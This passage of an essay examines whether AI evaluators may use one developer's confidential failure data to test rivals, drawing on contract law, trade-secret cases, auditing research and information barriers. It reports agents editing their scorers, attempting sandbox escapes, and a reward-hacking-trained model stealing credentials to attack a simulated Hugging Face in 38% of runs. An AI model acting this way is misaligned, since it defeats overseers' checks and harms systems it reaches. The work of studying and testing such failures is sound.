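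Anthropic itself, not an outside evaluator, then built a simulated version of the attack and ran it on its own models. It used its own auditing system, in which an automated auditor sets up situations and tries to draw out misbehaviour. A simpler version, called Petri, is public.

In the simulation, a model receives a hacking task that it cannot complete honestly and a warning that exploiting an unrelated weakness doesn't count. The model can reach the answer only by exploiting a simulated package store to get administrator credentials and control of a machine with internet access, then uploading a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face. The dataset leaks a token that the model can use to read private data. Other "agents" have left notes on a message board explaining how to do it. Anthropic made the individual exploits easy because it wanted to measure willingness more than skill.

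None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs (error bar about 26% to 52%). Anthropic takes this as a sign that a lot of reward hacking in training might raise the risk of such an attack.

Anthropic tested two other scenarios at the same time. One was a hacking task that could be solved only by going out of bounds, and it reproduced behaviour seen in Anthropic's own incidents and in the one UK AISI had reported. The other replaced cybersecurity with ordinary software work, data engineering and system maintenance, using tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in.

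| Model | Severe harm in the hacking task | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

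Tests using a close copy of OpenAI's incident revealed no problems in any of these models, while tests using looser scenarios revealed many. An evaluator that tested Anthropic's Claude with only the exact attack from OpenAI's incident would have found no problems. The percentages in different columns aren't strictly comparable, since the Hugging Face attack takes more steps and comes with an explicit warning, but the pattern fits the earlier point about copied scenarios.

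Anthropic itself has doubts about the figures. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in the hacking task are probably higher than a fixed test would give. In every harmful run of that task, the model had also expressed the belief that the situation was in some way fake, which was correct. A test made from a real failure may therefore lose the real consequences that mattered in the original, along with the evidence of them that the model had.

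Even with these flaws, the episode is good evidence that a developer can quickly turn a rival's failure into a working test. The attack took place in July, and Anthropic had published results from its imitation by 9 September. It has since added all three scenarios to its standard pre-release tests. It had never before tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and its earlier pre-release checks had not shown misconduct this severe.

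An evaluator that had learned about the failure in confidence, rather than from public sources, could have written the same scenarios. However, Anthropic's case is not evidence that any evaluator has done so, because Anthropic is a developer, was testing its own models, and named its source.

### Companies that share an auditor

Financial auditors, like AI evaluators, work for competing clients and promise each of them confidentiality. Researchers studying auditors can use data from thousands of companies with known auditors and published accounts.

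In *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability*, Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe (2014) compared pairs of US companies in the same industry and year, from 1987 to 2011. Among clients of the four largest audit firms, two companies with the same auditor had more similar earnings and accruals (the accounting adjustments that separate profit from cash) than two companies with different auditors. They attribute this to each audit firm's "style", its in-house rules for applying accounting standards.

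This is evidence that a shared auditor can influence the companies it audits, but that influence needn't involve confidential information. A firm that applied one rulebook to all its clients would produce the same pattern without passing information between them. An AI evaluator that ran the same standard tests on every model would be doing much the same thing. Similar companies may also tend to choose the same auditor.

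Mergers are a closer parallel to the silent carrying of knowledge between clients, because one client could profit from what the auditor knows about another. *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux, Litov and colleagues, 2016) examined deals in which the buyer and the target had the same audit firm before the acquisition. These made up nearly a quarter of acquisitions of public companies. Buyers in these deals paid lower premiums over the target's market price, which is consistent with information about the target having reached them through the auditor.

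A more innocent explanation is that a buyer may find the target's accounts easier to understand and trust when the same firm has audited both companies. Cai, Kim, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Common Auditors in M&A Transactions*, favour a similar explanation, in which the common auditor reduces uncertainty and the companies make better deals. Buyers may also be drawn to targets that resemble them, and that resemblance may be why they share an auditor. A lower premium alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

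Bianchi, Falsetta, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2019) studied individual auditors instead of firms. In Italy, small panels of auditors jointly oversee a company, and one auditor may sit on several panels with different colleagues. *Joint Audit Engagements and Client Tax Avoidance* uses these shared panels to map who has worked with whom. Companies with better-connected auditors tended to avoid more tax. Auditors may have carried ways of saving tax from one panel to the next. But companies keen to save tax may also seek out well-connected auditors, and such auditors may be better at their jobs.

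All three results are associations, and none of the researchers could directly observe confidential knowledge being passed on. The results make it more plausible that knowledge spreads through a shared checker, but they don't show how often this happens among AI evaluators. Clients also want tax advice, whereas a developer may not welcome a test that its model is likely to fail.

Researchers could not simply repeat these studies on AI developers either. Six developers make only 15 pairs, far too few to separate the effect of a shared evaluator from everything else two companies have in common. The auditing researchers could also compare published accounts, whereas most of an evaluator's tests are private.

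### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from comparing an evaluator's dated tests with developers' confidential incident logs. Software teams usually keep every dated version of their code, so an evaluator could establish when each test first appeared and how it changed. Developer A's log would show when a failure occurred and when the evaluator learned of it. A reviewer with access to both could look for tests that the evaluator wrote for developer B after it learned of A's failure but before the public did.

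The Hugging Face attack is nearly useless for this purpose because it became public within weeks, and any evaluator then had a good reason to test for something similar. The reviewer would need failures that stayed secret for months, preferably ones that nobody has published.

It would also help to know how often evaluators come up with the same test without inside knowledge. Suppose, hypothetically, that the logs contain 40 failures that stayed secret for at least six months. In that time, evaluators that knew about the failures wrote matching tests for 14 of them, while comparable evaluators that didn't know wrote matching tests for six. The difference suggests that about eight of the 14 tests were written because of confidential knowledge, though the reviewer couldn't tell which eight.

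That estimate could be too high. An evaluator often finds a failure because it was already interested in that kind of failure, so it might have run the later test anyway. Incidents that companies report to evaluators on their own initiative, like some of those METR collected, would be more informative, because the evaluator's interests had less influence on which failures it heard about.

Dated code still wouldn't show whether an evaluator had run its usual tests but read the results more suspiciously. An evaluator could measure the effect of knowing about a secret failure by telling a random half of its staff about it, then asking both groups to design tests for the same new model and read its transcripts. If the informed group found the failure more often, the difference would show how much the knowledge helped, but not whether anyone had used such knowledge in the past.

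Some of the necessary records may be created for other reasons. The Decoder reported in July that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. The evaluators' records may be harder to get. Evaluators guard their tests closely because a developer that knows a test can train its model to pass it. They would have to open their whole history to a reviewer whom developers also trusted with information about the developers' failures. METR already has much of that trust, but it could hardly be the reviewer because its own tests would be among those under review.

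## Whether confidentiality forbids using the knowledge or only revealing it

Suppose a reviewer finds in an evaluator's records that a test for developer B came from a confidential failure at developer A. The evaluator might reply that it kept its word, since it never told B or anyone else what happened at A. That reply is good only if the evaluator promised not to reveal the failure and made no promise about using it.

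The evaluator broke its contract with A if three things are true: what it saw A's agent do is A's confidential information, designing a test from that information counts as using it, and the evaluator agreed to use such information only in its work for A. The breach would have happened when it designed the test, even if it never told anyone what it saw. But a lesson can become so general that it is no longer A's information, or so much a part of how a researcher works that nobody could say she was using it.

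Public accounts of evaluators' contracts mostly cover publication. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared how eight developers treat outside evaluators, including whether evaluators need approval to publish and whether the developer logs their queries. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. An evaluator could follow all such publication rules and still use what it had learned to build its next test.

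### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts, which it called illustrative, from its agreements with the outside assessors who test its models before release. They probably come from at least two agreements, because two of them refer to a "Supplier" and its "Work Product" while the last refers to a "Researcher", a "Receiving Party" and "Proprietary Information". An assessor may have signed only some of these terms, so an exception in one excerpt does not necessarily soften a strict rule in another.

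Under the strictest excerpt, confidential information includes "any information, materials or knowledge regarding OpenAI" and its products, technology or research that the assessor receives or gains access to through its services. Because the definition includes "knowledge", information can be confidential even if nobody wrote it down. If an OpenAI engineer mentioned over lunch that a model had edited its scorer during training, that remark would be confidential, as would anything the assessor saw for itself. Another excerpt adds the outputs of unreleased models, which would cover the transcripts.

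Suppose developer A in the invented case is OpenAI. The evaluator could argue that its one-sentence lesson is knowledge about agents in general, not "regarding OpenAI". That argument is fair if the lesson is only in a researcher's head, but much weaker if she put it in her report to OpenAI, because the assessor's work product is also confidential, whether or not it concerns OpenAI.

The same excerpt then forbids the assessor from using confidential information, "commercially or otherwise", for anything except its services to OpenAI. This restriction on use is separate from the ban on disclosure that follows it. On these terms, the third part of the argument against the evaluator looks sound, because a test of Anthropic's model is not a service to OpenAI.

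The excerpt on research is more permissive. It lets assessors use their work product for research and for academic, scientific or educational purposes, either under rights they keep or under a license back from OpenAI. The use must be non-commercial and can't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI must approve any publication or disclosure in advance. An evaluator could claim that testing whether B's agent edits its scorer is research, that it is using only its own findings, and that it has disclosed nothing. This excerpt is probably the best support in OpenAI's published material for using the knowledge without revealing it.

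The licence is limited, though. It covers the assessor's work product, not OpenAI's incident logs or what its staff said about training. A commercial evaluator paid by B would struggle to call the test non-commercial. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, would find this easier. OpenAI could also object that the licence exists so that assessors can write about the model they tested, and that extending it to tests of competitors' models would leave little of the use restriction.

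In the last excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after the disclosure, unless the information is a trade secret. This time limit will rarely help an evaluator such as METR, which can move from one developer's models to another's within weeks.

The excerpt also exempts from confidentiality what a researcher publishes non-commercially about model versions that OpenAI has released to the public, but not about unreleased versions. If OpenAI's released agent still edits its scorer, the evaluator can observe the behaviour again and work from that observation. This isn't possible if OpenAI trained the behaviour out before release, so the failures that a developer found and fixed are the hardest to carry lawfully into tests of another developer's models.

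Finally, the excerpt has a narrow exception for independent development. The evaluator must be able to document that its people developed the information without using OpenAI's, and those people must "have had no access" to OpenAI's. A researcher who has read the transcripts can't rely on this exception even if she would have thought of the test anyway, but a colleague who never saw them can if he didn't get the idea from her. The evaluator would need dated records to show that he developed the test independently.

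### Anthropic's general forms

Anthropic publishes standard agreements for its suppliers, which show the terms it asks for by default. Its evaluators may well have negotiated different terms.

Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) lets a consultant use confidential information only to provide services to Anthropic. Its exception for independent development is wider than OpenAI's because it has no condition about access. The confidentiality provision expires after five years unless the parties renew it. The consultant can't do similar work for another frontier AI company during the agreement or for up to six months afterwards. METR is very unlikely to have accepted this restriction, because it has overlapping agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

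Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) restricts the information a contractor brings in as well as what it takes out. The contractor promises not to use any third party's confidential information in its work, or bring it to Anthropic, unless both Anthropic and the third party agree in writing. An evaluator on these terms that used confidential knowledge of OpenAI's failure in a test of Claude could break its promises to both companies. Anthropic has an obvious reason to want this protection, since it doesn't want to find a competitor's secrets in work it paid for.

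The contractor also can't share Anthropic's confidential information with other providers of large language models without consent. A researcher would break this rule if she pasted her notes on Claude's failures into ChatGPT to help her write the next test, even before she ran it.

### Whether designing a test counts as use

None of these documents defines "use". Giving B's agent the same speed-up task that caught A's plainly uses knowledge of what happened at A. Setting a harder task or reading a transcript more slowly less clearly does.

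Courts and legal scholars have tended to read the word "use" broadly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of US law, counts relying on a trade secret to assist or speed up research as a use of it. On that reading, an evaluator uses its knowledge of developer A's failure when that knowledge helps it decide what to test, even if nothing from A appears in the finished test.

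English law is similar, and it matters here because several evaluators, including UK AISI and Faculty, are British. In *Terrapin v Builders Supply Co (Hayes)*, a dispute over prefabricated buildings, the judge found that the defendants had used confidential information as a "springboard" for their own product. He saw no difference in principle between information in documents and other kinds. The idea is that someone who learns something in confidence shouldn't get ahead of people who have to start from nothing. An evaluator that writes a test in an afternoon because it already knows where to look has that kind of advantage.

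An evaluator can also breach confidence without knowing that it is using the information. In *Seager v. Copydex Ltd* (Denning, Salmon and Winn, 1967), the inventor John Seager had told Copydex about a carpet grip during business negotiations. The negotiations failed, and Copydex later made a similar grip. The judges accepted that it had used Seager's idea unconsciously, but still held it liable. A later Canadian judgment, excerpted in Alexi's *Can a company be held liable for breach of confidence*, notes that Copydex had acted honestly and still owed reasonable compensation. So forgetting where the knowledge came from, as the IDEO designer did with his tools, wouldn't protect an evaluator, at least under English law.

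Lord Denning also considered information that is partly public and partly private, as information about reward hacking often is. In the passage that Alexi quotes, he told recipients to go to the public source and be no better placed than if they had relied on it alone. Anyone can build a test from METR's published account of o3. But an evaluator that has also seen A's agent can't lawfully use the unpublished detail that the agent cheated only after several honest attempts to set the difficulty of its task. In practice, it's very hard for a person who knows such a detail to design a test as if she didn't.

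The UK Supreme Court limited this liability in *Vestergaard Frandsen v Bestnet* (2013). A former Vestergaard employee had helped start a rival business selling insecticidal mosquito nets, which a consultant had developed using Vestergaard's secrets. The court held that she was not liable for breach of confidence, because she had never received those secrets and didn't know that he was using them. *Seager* still applies to people who did receive the information. If one of the evaluator's staff hears about a code-named failure and writes a test, with no idea that the information came from a confidential engagement, *Vestergaard* might protect him personally. It would protect the evaluator much less, because the evaluator received the information and signed the contract.

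### When a failure is a trade secret

A developer whose contract was badly drafted might still have a claim under trade-secret law, which can forbid an evaluator from using a secret even if she never reveals it. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it. Misappropriation includes "disclosure or use" without consent by a person who knew that she had acquired the secret under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) also makes it unlawful to use a trade secret in breach of a contractual duty to limit its use.

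Knowledge of a failure can be a trade secret, because knowing what doesn't work can save a competitor a lot of money. The official comments on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly all US states have adopted, give the example of long and expensive research proving that a certain process will not work. The preamble to the EU directive takes a similarly wide view, under which information can have commercial value if its unlawful use would probably harm its holder's ability to compete.

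Developer A would have a good claim over a full account of its failure, including which training reward produced it, how often it happened and which fixes A tried without success, because that could save developer B months. Its claim would be weak over the bare fact that agents sometimes edit their scorers, which has been public since June 2025. In the High Court case *De Maudsley v Palumbo* (1995), a man claimed that he had described his idea for a nightclub in confidence at a supper party. He lost, and one of the issues was whether the idea was too vague to protect. The idea that "agents exploit how they are scored" is similarly vague.

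A would also have difficulty suing B. Under both laws, B's liability for using the secret usually depends on whether it knew, or had reason to know, that the secret reached it through a breach of duty. A developer that receives only a test result has little reason to suspect this, so the evaluator's silence protects B as well as the evaluator. If the evaluator told B that it had seen the same thing at another company, B might have to ask questions before using the result.

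Some exceptions protect people who act in the public interest, but they mainly cover disclosure. The US statute, as published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The EU directive protects people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. An evaluator who reported A's agent to the authorities for breaking into a hospital's computers might therefore have better protection than one who told no one and used the knowledge to build a test. The directive also has an exception for legally recognised legitimate interests, which a court might stretch to cover safety testing. The directive's preamble leaves public authorities' duties of confidentiality in place, so government evaluators get no special freedom.

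### What a researcher may keep

The law lets people keep using the skills they learned in a job. The leading English case is *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, in which a sales manager left a poultry company and started a competing business, using what he knew about its customers and prices. Brightmine's *Faccenda Chicken Ltd v Fowler and others* reports that the Court of Appeal allowed this because the former employees had not agreed to any restriction on competing.

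In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, the trial judge distinguished information that becomes part of an employee's skill from specific trade secrets, which stay the employer's even if the employee has "learned by heart" every detail. On appeal, the court listed several factors for identifying protected information, according to *Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, a digest of the ruling. They include whether the employer had impressed on the employee that the information was confidential and whether it was easy to separate from information the employee was free to use.

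That last factor helps the experienced reader of transcripts, who can't separate what she learned from A's transcripts from what she learned from all the others. In *Printers and Finishers Limited v Holloway*, the judge thought an employee's memories of particular features of his old employer's printing plant were not readily separable from his general skill, and that no honest person of average intelligence would see anything wrong in using them for a new employer. The EU directive also gives no ground for limiting workers' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" when they change jobs.

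These rules help an evaluator less than they would help one of its researchers who moved to another job. In *Faccenda* the employment contract had no express term about confidential information, so the court had to decide what the law would imply. OpenAI's strict excerpt expressly restricts use, and the judge in *Coco v Clark* observed that where there is a contract, the main question is what it means. Courts also hesitate to keep a person who changes jobs from earning a living, but METR is an organisation that wants to keep working for A and B at the same time.

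The boundary between skill and secrets is also unsettled, and *Lancashire Fires Ltd v S A Lyons and Co Ltd* says it can be very hard to draw on the facts. *The Trade Secrets Regulations and Faccenda Class 2 Information*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, discusses a 2020 decision about travel agents who took client information to a competitor. The judge treated some information as trade secrets even though *Faccenda* had seemed to let former employees use it. The post describes this as surprising at first glance, but the competitor's appeal failed in 2021.

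### Residuals clauses

Contracting parties can settle much of this in advance with a residuals clause, which is common in agreements between technology companies. A typical clause lets the recipient use, for any purpose, whatever its staff retain in their unaided memory after proper access to the other side's information. It usually excludes anything they memorised on purpose, and it grants no licence to patents or copyrights.

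If the evaluator's contract with A had such a clause, the third part of the argument against the evaluator would fail for anything its researchers remembered. A researcher who remembered that A's agent had edited its scorer could design the database test without breaking her promise, but she couldn't go back to A's transcripts for details or copy A's timing program. The clause would not obviously cover an AI agent that searched stored transcripts for ideas, because searching files is not the same as a person's unaided memory. This could matter a good deal, since METR and Redwood relied heavily on AI agents to get through the material at OpenAI.

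The clause would also weaken a trade-secret claim, since the US and EU laws both concern use without the owner's consent, and A would have consented to some use. It might even help the evaluator with B. Anthropic's contractor form requires the consultant to guarantee that it has the right to use any ideas and techniques it gained while working for others. Without A's permission in some form, an evaluator using what it learned from A couldn't truthfully give that guarantee.

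Neither OpenAI's excerpts nor the confidentiality terms in Anthropic's two forms contain a residuals clause. A developer might refuse one because a lesson about a failure may be only a sentence long, which makes it easy to remember.

### The accountants' rules

Accountants have faced the same problem for much longer, and their professional codes disagree on it. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) restricts use as well as disclosure in subsection 114 of its international code of ethics. An accountant who takes on a new client may use prior experience but not confidential information from an earlier relationship. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has an equivalent rule, 1.700, which forbids an accountant in public practice to disclose a client's confidential information without the client's specific consent, but the rule itself doesn't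 mention use.

An AICPA ethics ruling covers a case much like that of an evaluator who uses what they learned from one developer to test another's models without revealing it. In the ruling, a client asks an accountant to study whether it should adopt a new electronic ticketing system. The accountant recently studied the system for one of the client's competitors and formed a low opinion of it. The AICPA said she should tell the new client about her reservations without giving details of the earlier engagement. But if the new client would clearly know where her reservations came from, and the information is sensitive, she should get the competitor's permission before taking the work.

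An evaluator working under that ruling could let A's failure guide its test of B, and even warn B about it, provided that B couldn't work out whose failure it was. B often could, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Under the IESBA's rule, the evaluator would first have to decide whether the lesson was experience or information, the same difficulty the English judges had. Neither code binds AI evaluators unless they are accountants, and neither would override a contract with stricter terms. But the codes show that a profession can reasonably restrict using the knowledge or only revealing it.

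### Information barriers and METR

An evaluator could also try to exclude anyone who knows about A's failure from B's test. It could do this with an information barrier, a set of rules and technical controls that keep one client's information from staff who work for another.

Courts have been wary of barriers that firms put up in a hurry. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998), the accounting firm had helped Prince Jefri Bolkiah of Brunei with private litigation and learned a great deal about his finances. It then agreed to investigate matters involving the prince for the Brunei Investment Agency. KPMG put different people on the new job and tried to keep the prince's information from them, but the House of Lords stopped the work. The firm owed its former client a duty not to misuse his information as well as not to disclose it. It had to show that there was no real risk of either, and an improvised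 barrier within a single department did not show that. The judges thought an effective barrier would normally be an established part of a firm's organisation.

METR starts well by that standard, because its barrier is permanent and it teaches the rules to new staff in one-to-one sessions with mock questioning. METR describes a system in which everything staff write carries one of six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model know what it can do, when the evaluation will happen or whose model it is. Even among themselves, they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only they can query the model and read its answers, and they work on a secret copy of METR's code.

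METR also tells its staff to watch for less obvious leaks, such as forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside knowledge. A forecaster, like a test designer, can act on what she knows without disclosing anything.

Under a second scheme, for data security, METR sorts its data into four categories. According to METR (2026), the most sensitive category includes "internal incidents", along with model architectures, training processes and release dates. The next covers evaluation results and outputs from private models. So if A's staff told METR about an incident, METR would put it in the top category, but if METR's own testing had caught the agent editing its scorer, the transcript would go one category lower. METR keeps both categories behind information barriers.

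But METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely within the organisation, and eventually publishes much of this work. Suppose a researcher sees A's agent cheat and then writes the database test. The transcript stays behind the barrier, but the test mentions neither A nor its model and seems to count as METR's own work, so colleagues outside the project could presumably open it. They could then learn from A's failure without seeing the transcript. METR could prevent this by keeping such tasks in the project's secret copy of the code, but the researcher would still remember the idea when she started testing B's model. METR's account of its measures includes no rule against working on one developer's model after another's.

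Some of METR's work also deliberately covers several competitors at once. A barrier around the work for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) would have kept four competitors' secrets together inside it, unless METR had also divided the team.

Barriers can also fail by accident. In May 2026 METR found that some data from sensitive models had ended up in a database meant only for less sensitive material. An outside security researcher reported a bug in METR's public transcript viewer that could have exposed that data. METR believes that nobody took anything. An organisation can at least find and remove a transcript that is in the wrong database.

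### Which tests break the promise

The answer depends on the contract and on how much detail from A's failure remains in the test. If the contract forbids only disclosure, a test breaches it only if the test reveals something about A. The table shows how other possible contract terms apply at each of the four levels of generality, assuming the failure is still secret and A hasn't agreed to the test.

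| What the evaluator does at B | Use allowed only for A's engagement | The same, with a residuals clause |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the same scenario | Clear breach | Breach if it worked from A's files; arguable if it worked from memory |
| Tests the same mechanism in a new setting | Arguable, probably a breach | Probably no breach if it worked from memory |
| Tests the wider class of behaviour | Arguable, probably no breach | No breach if it worked from memory |
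| Reads the results with closer attention | Usually no breach | No breach |

Copying the scenario is easy to judge, because the task and the conditions come straight from a confidential engagement. The evaluator's only real defence would be a research licence like OpenAI's, if it had one, and that defence would be weak if the task included anything A's staff had told it.

The database test is a harder case. The one idea it keeps from A is already public, and an evaluator that could show it had worked from METR's post on o3 would have a decent defence. But if the evaluator wouldn't have built this test without seeing A's agent, it got the kind of head start that Lord Denning warned against. If nobody had published the idea, the breach would be nearly as clear as with a copied scenario.

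A test for the wider class of failures contains so little from developer A that A would struggle to identify any of its own information in it. A broad enough use restriction could technically still apply, since the evaluator learned something at A and acted on it. But it would be strange to read that restriction as barring the evaluator from ever again asking whether agents exploit their scoring.

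Closer attention is usually just skill, except when somebody writes down what prompted it. If the researcher turned her suspicion into instructions for an automated judge, and those instructions described what A's agent had done, she would have made a document from A's information and used it at B. The evaluator that ran its old database test 500 times instead of 20 is an intermediate case, because it took from A only a reason to keep running the test. A strict reading of OpenAI's terms might make even that a breach, but a court seems unlikely to award A much for the extra 480 runs.

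## Whether a test reveals where it came from

Even if developer A's contract forbids only disclosure, a test can reveal A's failure without the evaluator saying anything. Suppose developer B finds that the evaluator gave B's agent the speed-up task with a timing program the agent could edit, and made the task so hard that honest attempts almost always fail. B's engineers would probably conclude that the evaluator expected an agent to cheat under exactly those conditions, and they might wonder which developer's agent had already done so.

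### What the receiving developer sees

An evaluator that tests an unreleased model through the developer's interface sends every prompt to the developer's servers. If the developer keeps logs, its staff can read the test afterwards, including any file the agent opened.

Some developers have signed the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), which commits them not to store or analyse the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without express permission. For the evaluations of GPT-5, OpenAI provided "zero-data retention where needed", which suggests that some evaluators didn't get it.

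Anthropic, by contrast, keeps prompts and answers from its strongest models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse shows up only across many requests, according to its *Covered Models*. Automated systems check the stored data for harmful content, and a test of whether an agent will break into something could easily look harmful. Evaluators may be able to negotiate better terms. But the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles, declined to run its private tests on Claude Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. This kept the puzzles private but left the foundation without a verified score to publish.

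A promise to delete the data doesn't remove the risk. ARC Prize requires this promise from every company it tests, but it calls the puzzles in those tests "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. Embedded evaluators face a greater risk if they write their tests on the developer's laptops.

Google has tried a technical solution, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The test ran inside a sealed part of a cloud server. Cryptographic checks let Google confirm that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and let the evaluators confirm that Google couldn't see their prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and that Google couldn't see the responses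 either.

Hiding the responses would be a serious drawback in the database test, because B needs the transcripts to understand what its agent did. It's also probably harder to seal off an agent that works for hours with many tools than a list of prompts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Position* (2025) that effective outside evaluation needs "mutual privacy" between the developer and the evaluator. When the evaluator silently carries knowledge of A's failures into B's test, A becomes a third party with its own secret.

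Even if B never sees the test, it will read the report. B has to know that its agent altered a checking program to fix the problem, and that finding tells B what the evaluator was looking for. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* accepts that developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, that the public shouldn't get. It also asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test, and it lists the date of the test data among the details to describe. An evaluator that based the test on A's failure without saying so couldn't fully explain why it developed the test, and an honest date might show that it wrote the test a week after it finished work at A.

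### Guessing the source

B can start from a short list of possible sources, because there are few frontier developers and evaluators' clients are often public. OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the groups that have tested its models. The UK AI Security Institute has published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in December 2025 it announced a closer partnership with Google DeepMind. METR's codenames hide a developer's identity only temporarily, because METR's reports usually name the developer eventually.

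B can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a test should change its beliefs. B starts with a probability for each explanation before it sees the test, called the prior. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the chance that the evaluator would run such a test if that explanation were true. It then divides each product by the sum of the products. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

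Suppose B initially thinks there is a 70% chance that the test has no private source, meaning that the evaluator thought of it independently or took it from published work. B gives each of the three other developers the evaluator has worked with, A, C and D, a 10% chance of being the source.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a very specific test | Probability after it | Likelihood of a generalised test | Probability after it |
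|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private source | 70% | 0.02 | 21.9% | 0.2 | 58.3% |
| Developer A | 10% | 0.4 | 62.5% | 0.4 | 16.7% |
| Developer C | 10% | 0.05 | 7.8% | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| Developer D | 10% | 0.05 | 7.8% | 0.3 | 12.5% |

The very specific test is the unusually hard speed-up task. An evaluator with no private source would seldom build that exact task, so the likelihood is 0.02. If the idea came from A, the likelihood is 0.4, because B knows that A trains its agents heavily on making code faster. C and D do less of this training, and a failure at either would more likely have led to a different test, so the likelihood is 0.05 for each.

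The products are 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for no private source, 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for A, and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 each for C and D. They add up to 0.064. Dividing 0.04 by 0.064 gives 62.5%, so B now thinks A is more likely than not to be the source.

For the generalised test, which offers an agent several ways to raise its score without doing the work, the products are 0.14, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, which add up to 0.24. A's share falls to about 17%, although its likelihood hasn't changed, because the other explanations now account for the test almost as well. Generalising does less to hide that there was a failure than to hide whose it was. The combined probability of A, C and D has risen from 30% to about 42%, so B still has some reason to suspect a private source.

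The result depends heavily on what B already knows. If A were the evaluator's only other client, A's probability would start at 30% instead of 10%, and the specific test would raise it to about 90%. An engineer who had left A for B might recognise the scenario at once. A published account of a similar failure would make A harder to identify. If it raised the likelihood of the specific test appearing without a private source from 0.02 to 0.2, A's probability would be only 21%. METR's post on o3 has probably had a similar effect on every test of whether agents tamper with their scorers.

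B could also be wrong. At 62.5%, it would mistakenly blame A more than a third of the time, even if all its assumptions were right. UK AISI's hacking runs in July 2026 looked like a copy of OpenAI's failure but apparently weren't. If B's suspicion spread, A might gain a reputation for a failure that happened at C, or at no developer at all.

### What it costs to protect the source

Making the test more general protects A much better, but the test may then miss the failure it was written to find. Suppose B's agent cheats only when the scorer is editable, the task is very hard and several honest attempts have already failed, and that it cheats in 10% of the runs that meet these conditions. A specific test can meet all three in every run, so 100 runs would almost certainly catch the agent. If only one in twenty runs of a general test meets them, 100 runs give the agent five chances to cheat.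 The chance of seeing no cheating in those five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so the general test would probably miss the problem at B.

The evaluator can avoid some of this loss, because the details that identify A often aren't the ones that cause the failure. File names and task wording could point to A but probably have little effect on whether an agent cheats. Task difficulty matters a lot and is hardly unique to A. One researcher quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* said the right question about a bad behaviour is how likely it is, what conditions make it more likely, and by what mechanism. A careful evaluator would keep those conditions and change everything else. This doesn't work if the failure depends on something only A has, such as an unusual tool its agents use to run code.

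Delaying the test makes it harder for B to connect it with the evaluator's work at A, and gives other people time to publish something similar. But B may release a model with the same fault in the meantime. Anthropic added Claude Fable 5 to its list of covered models in June 2026, Fable 5.1 at the end of August and Fable 5.2 in early November. An evaluator that held a test back for six months from the start of June would not have used it until after all three were added.

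The evaluator could also hide the test among many others, but it would stand out if it were much more specific than the rest or run far more often. If the evaluator can do 500 runs and divides them equally among ten tests, each gets 50. For a failure that occurs in 0.7% of runs, the chance of catching it then falls from about 97% to about 30%. The nine decoys might also reveal failures that nobody has seen before.

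Evaluators rarely have time to spare for decoys, though. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that short deadlines and limited access can make outside evaluations less rigorous. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but SecureBio had four for OpenAI's Astra. ARC Prize had so little time with Claude Opus 5 that it ran its newest test at only one of the model's reasoning settings (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Most decoys also wouldn't produce the results that France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends prioritising. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out which results matter to a decision.

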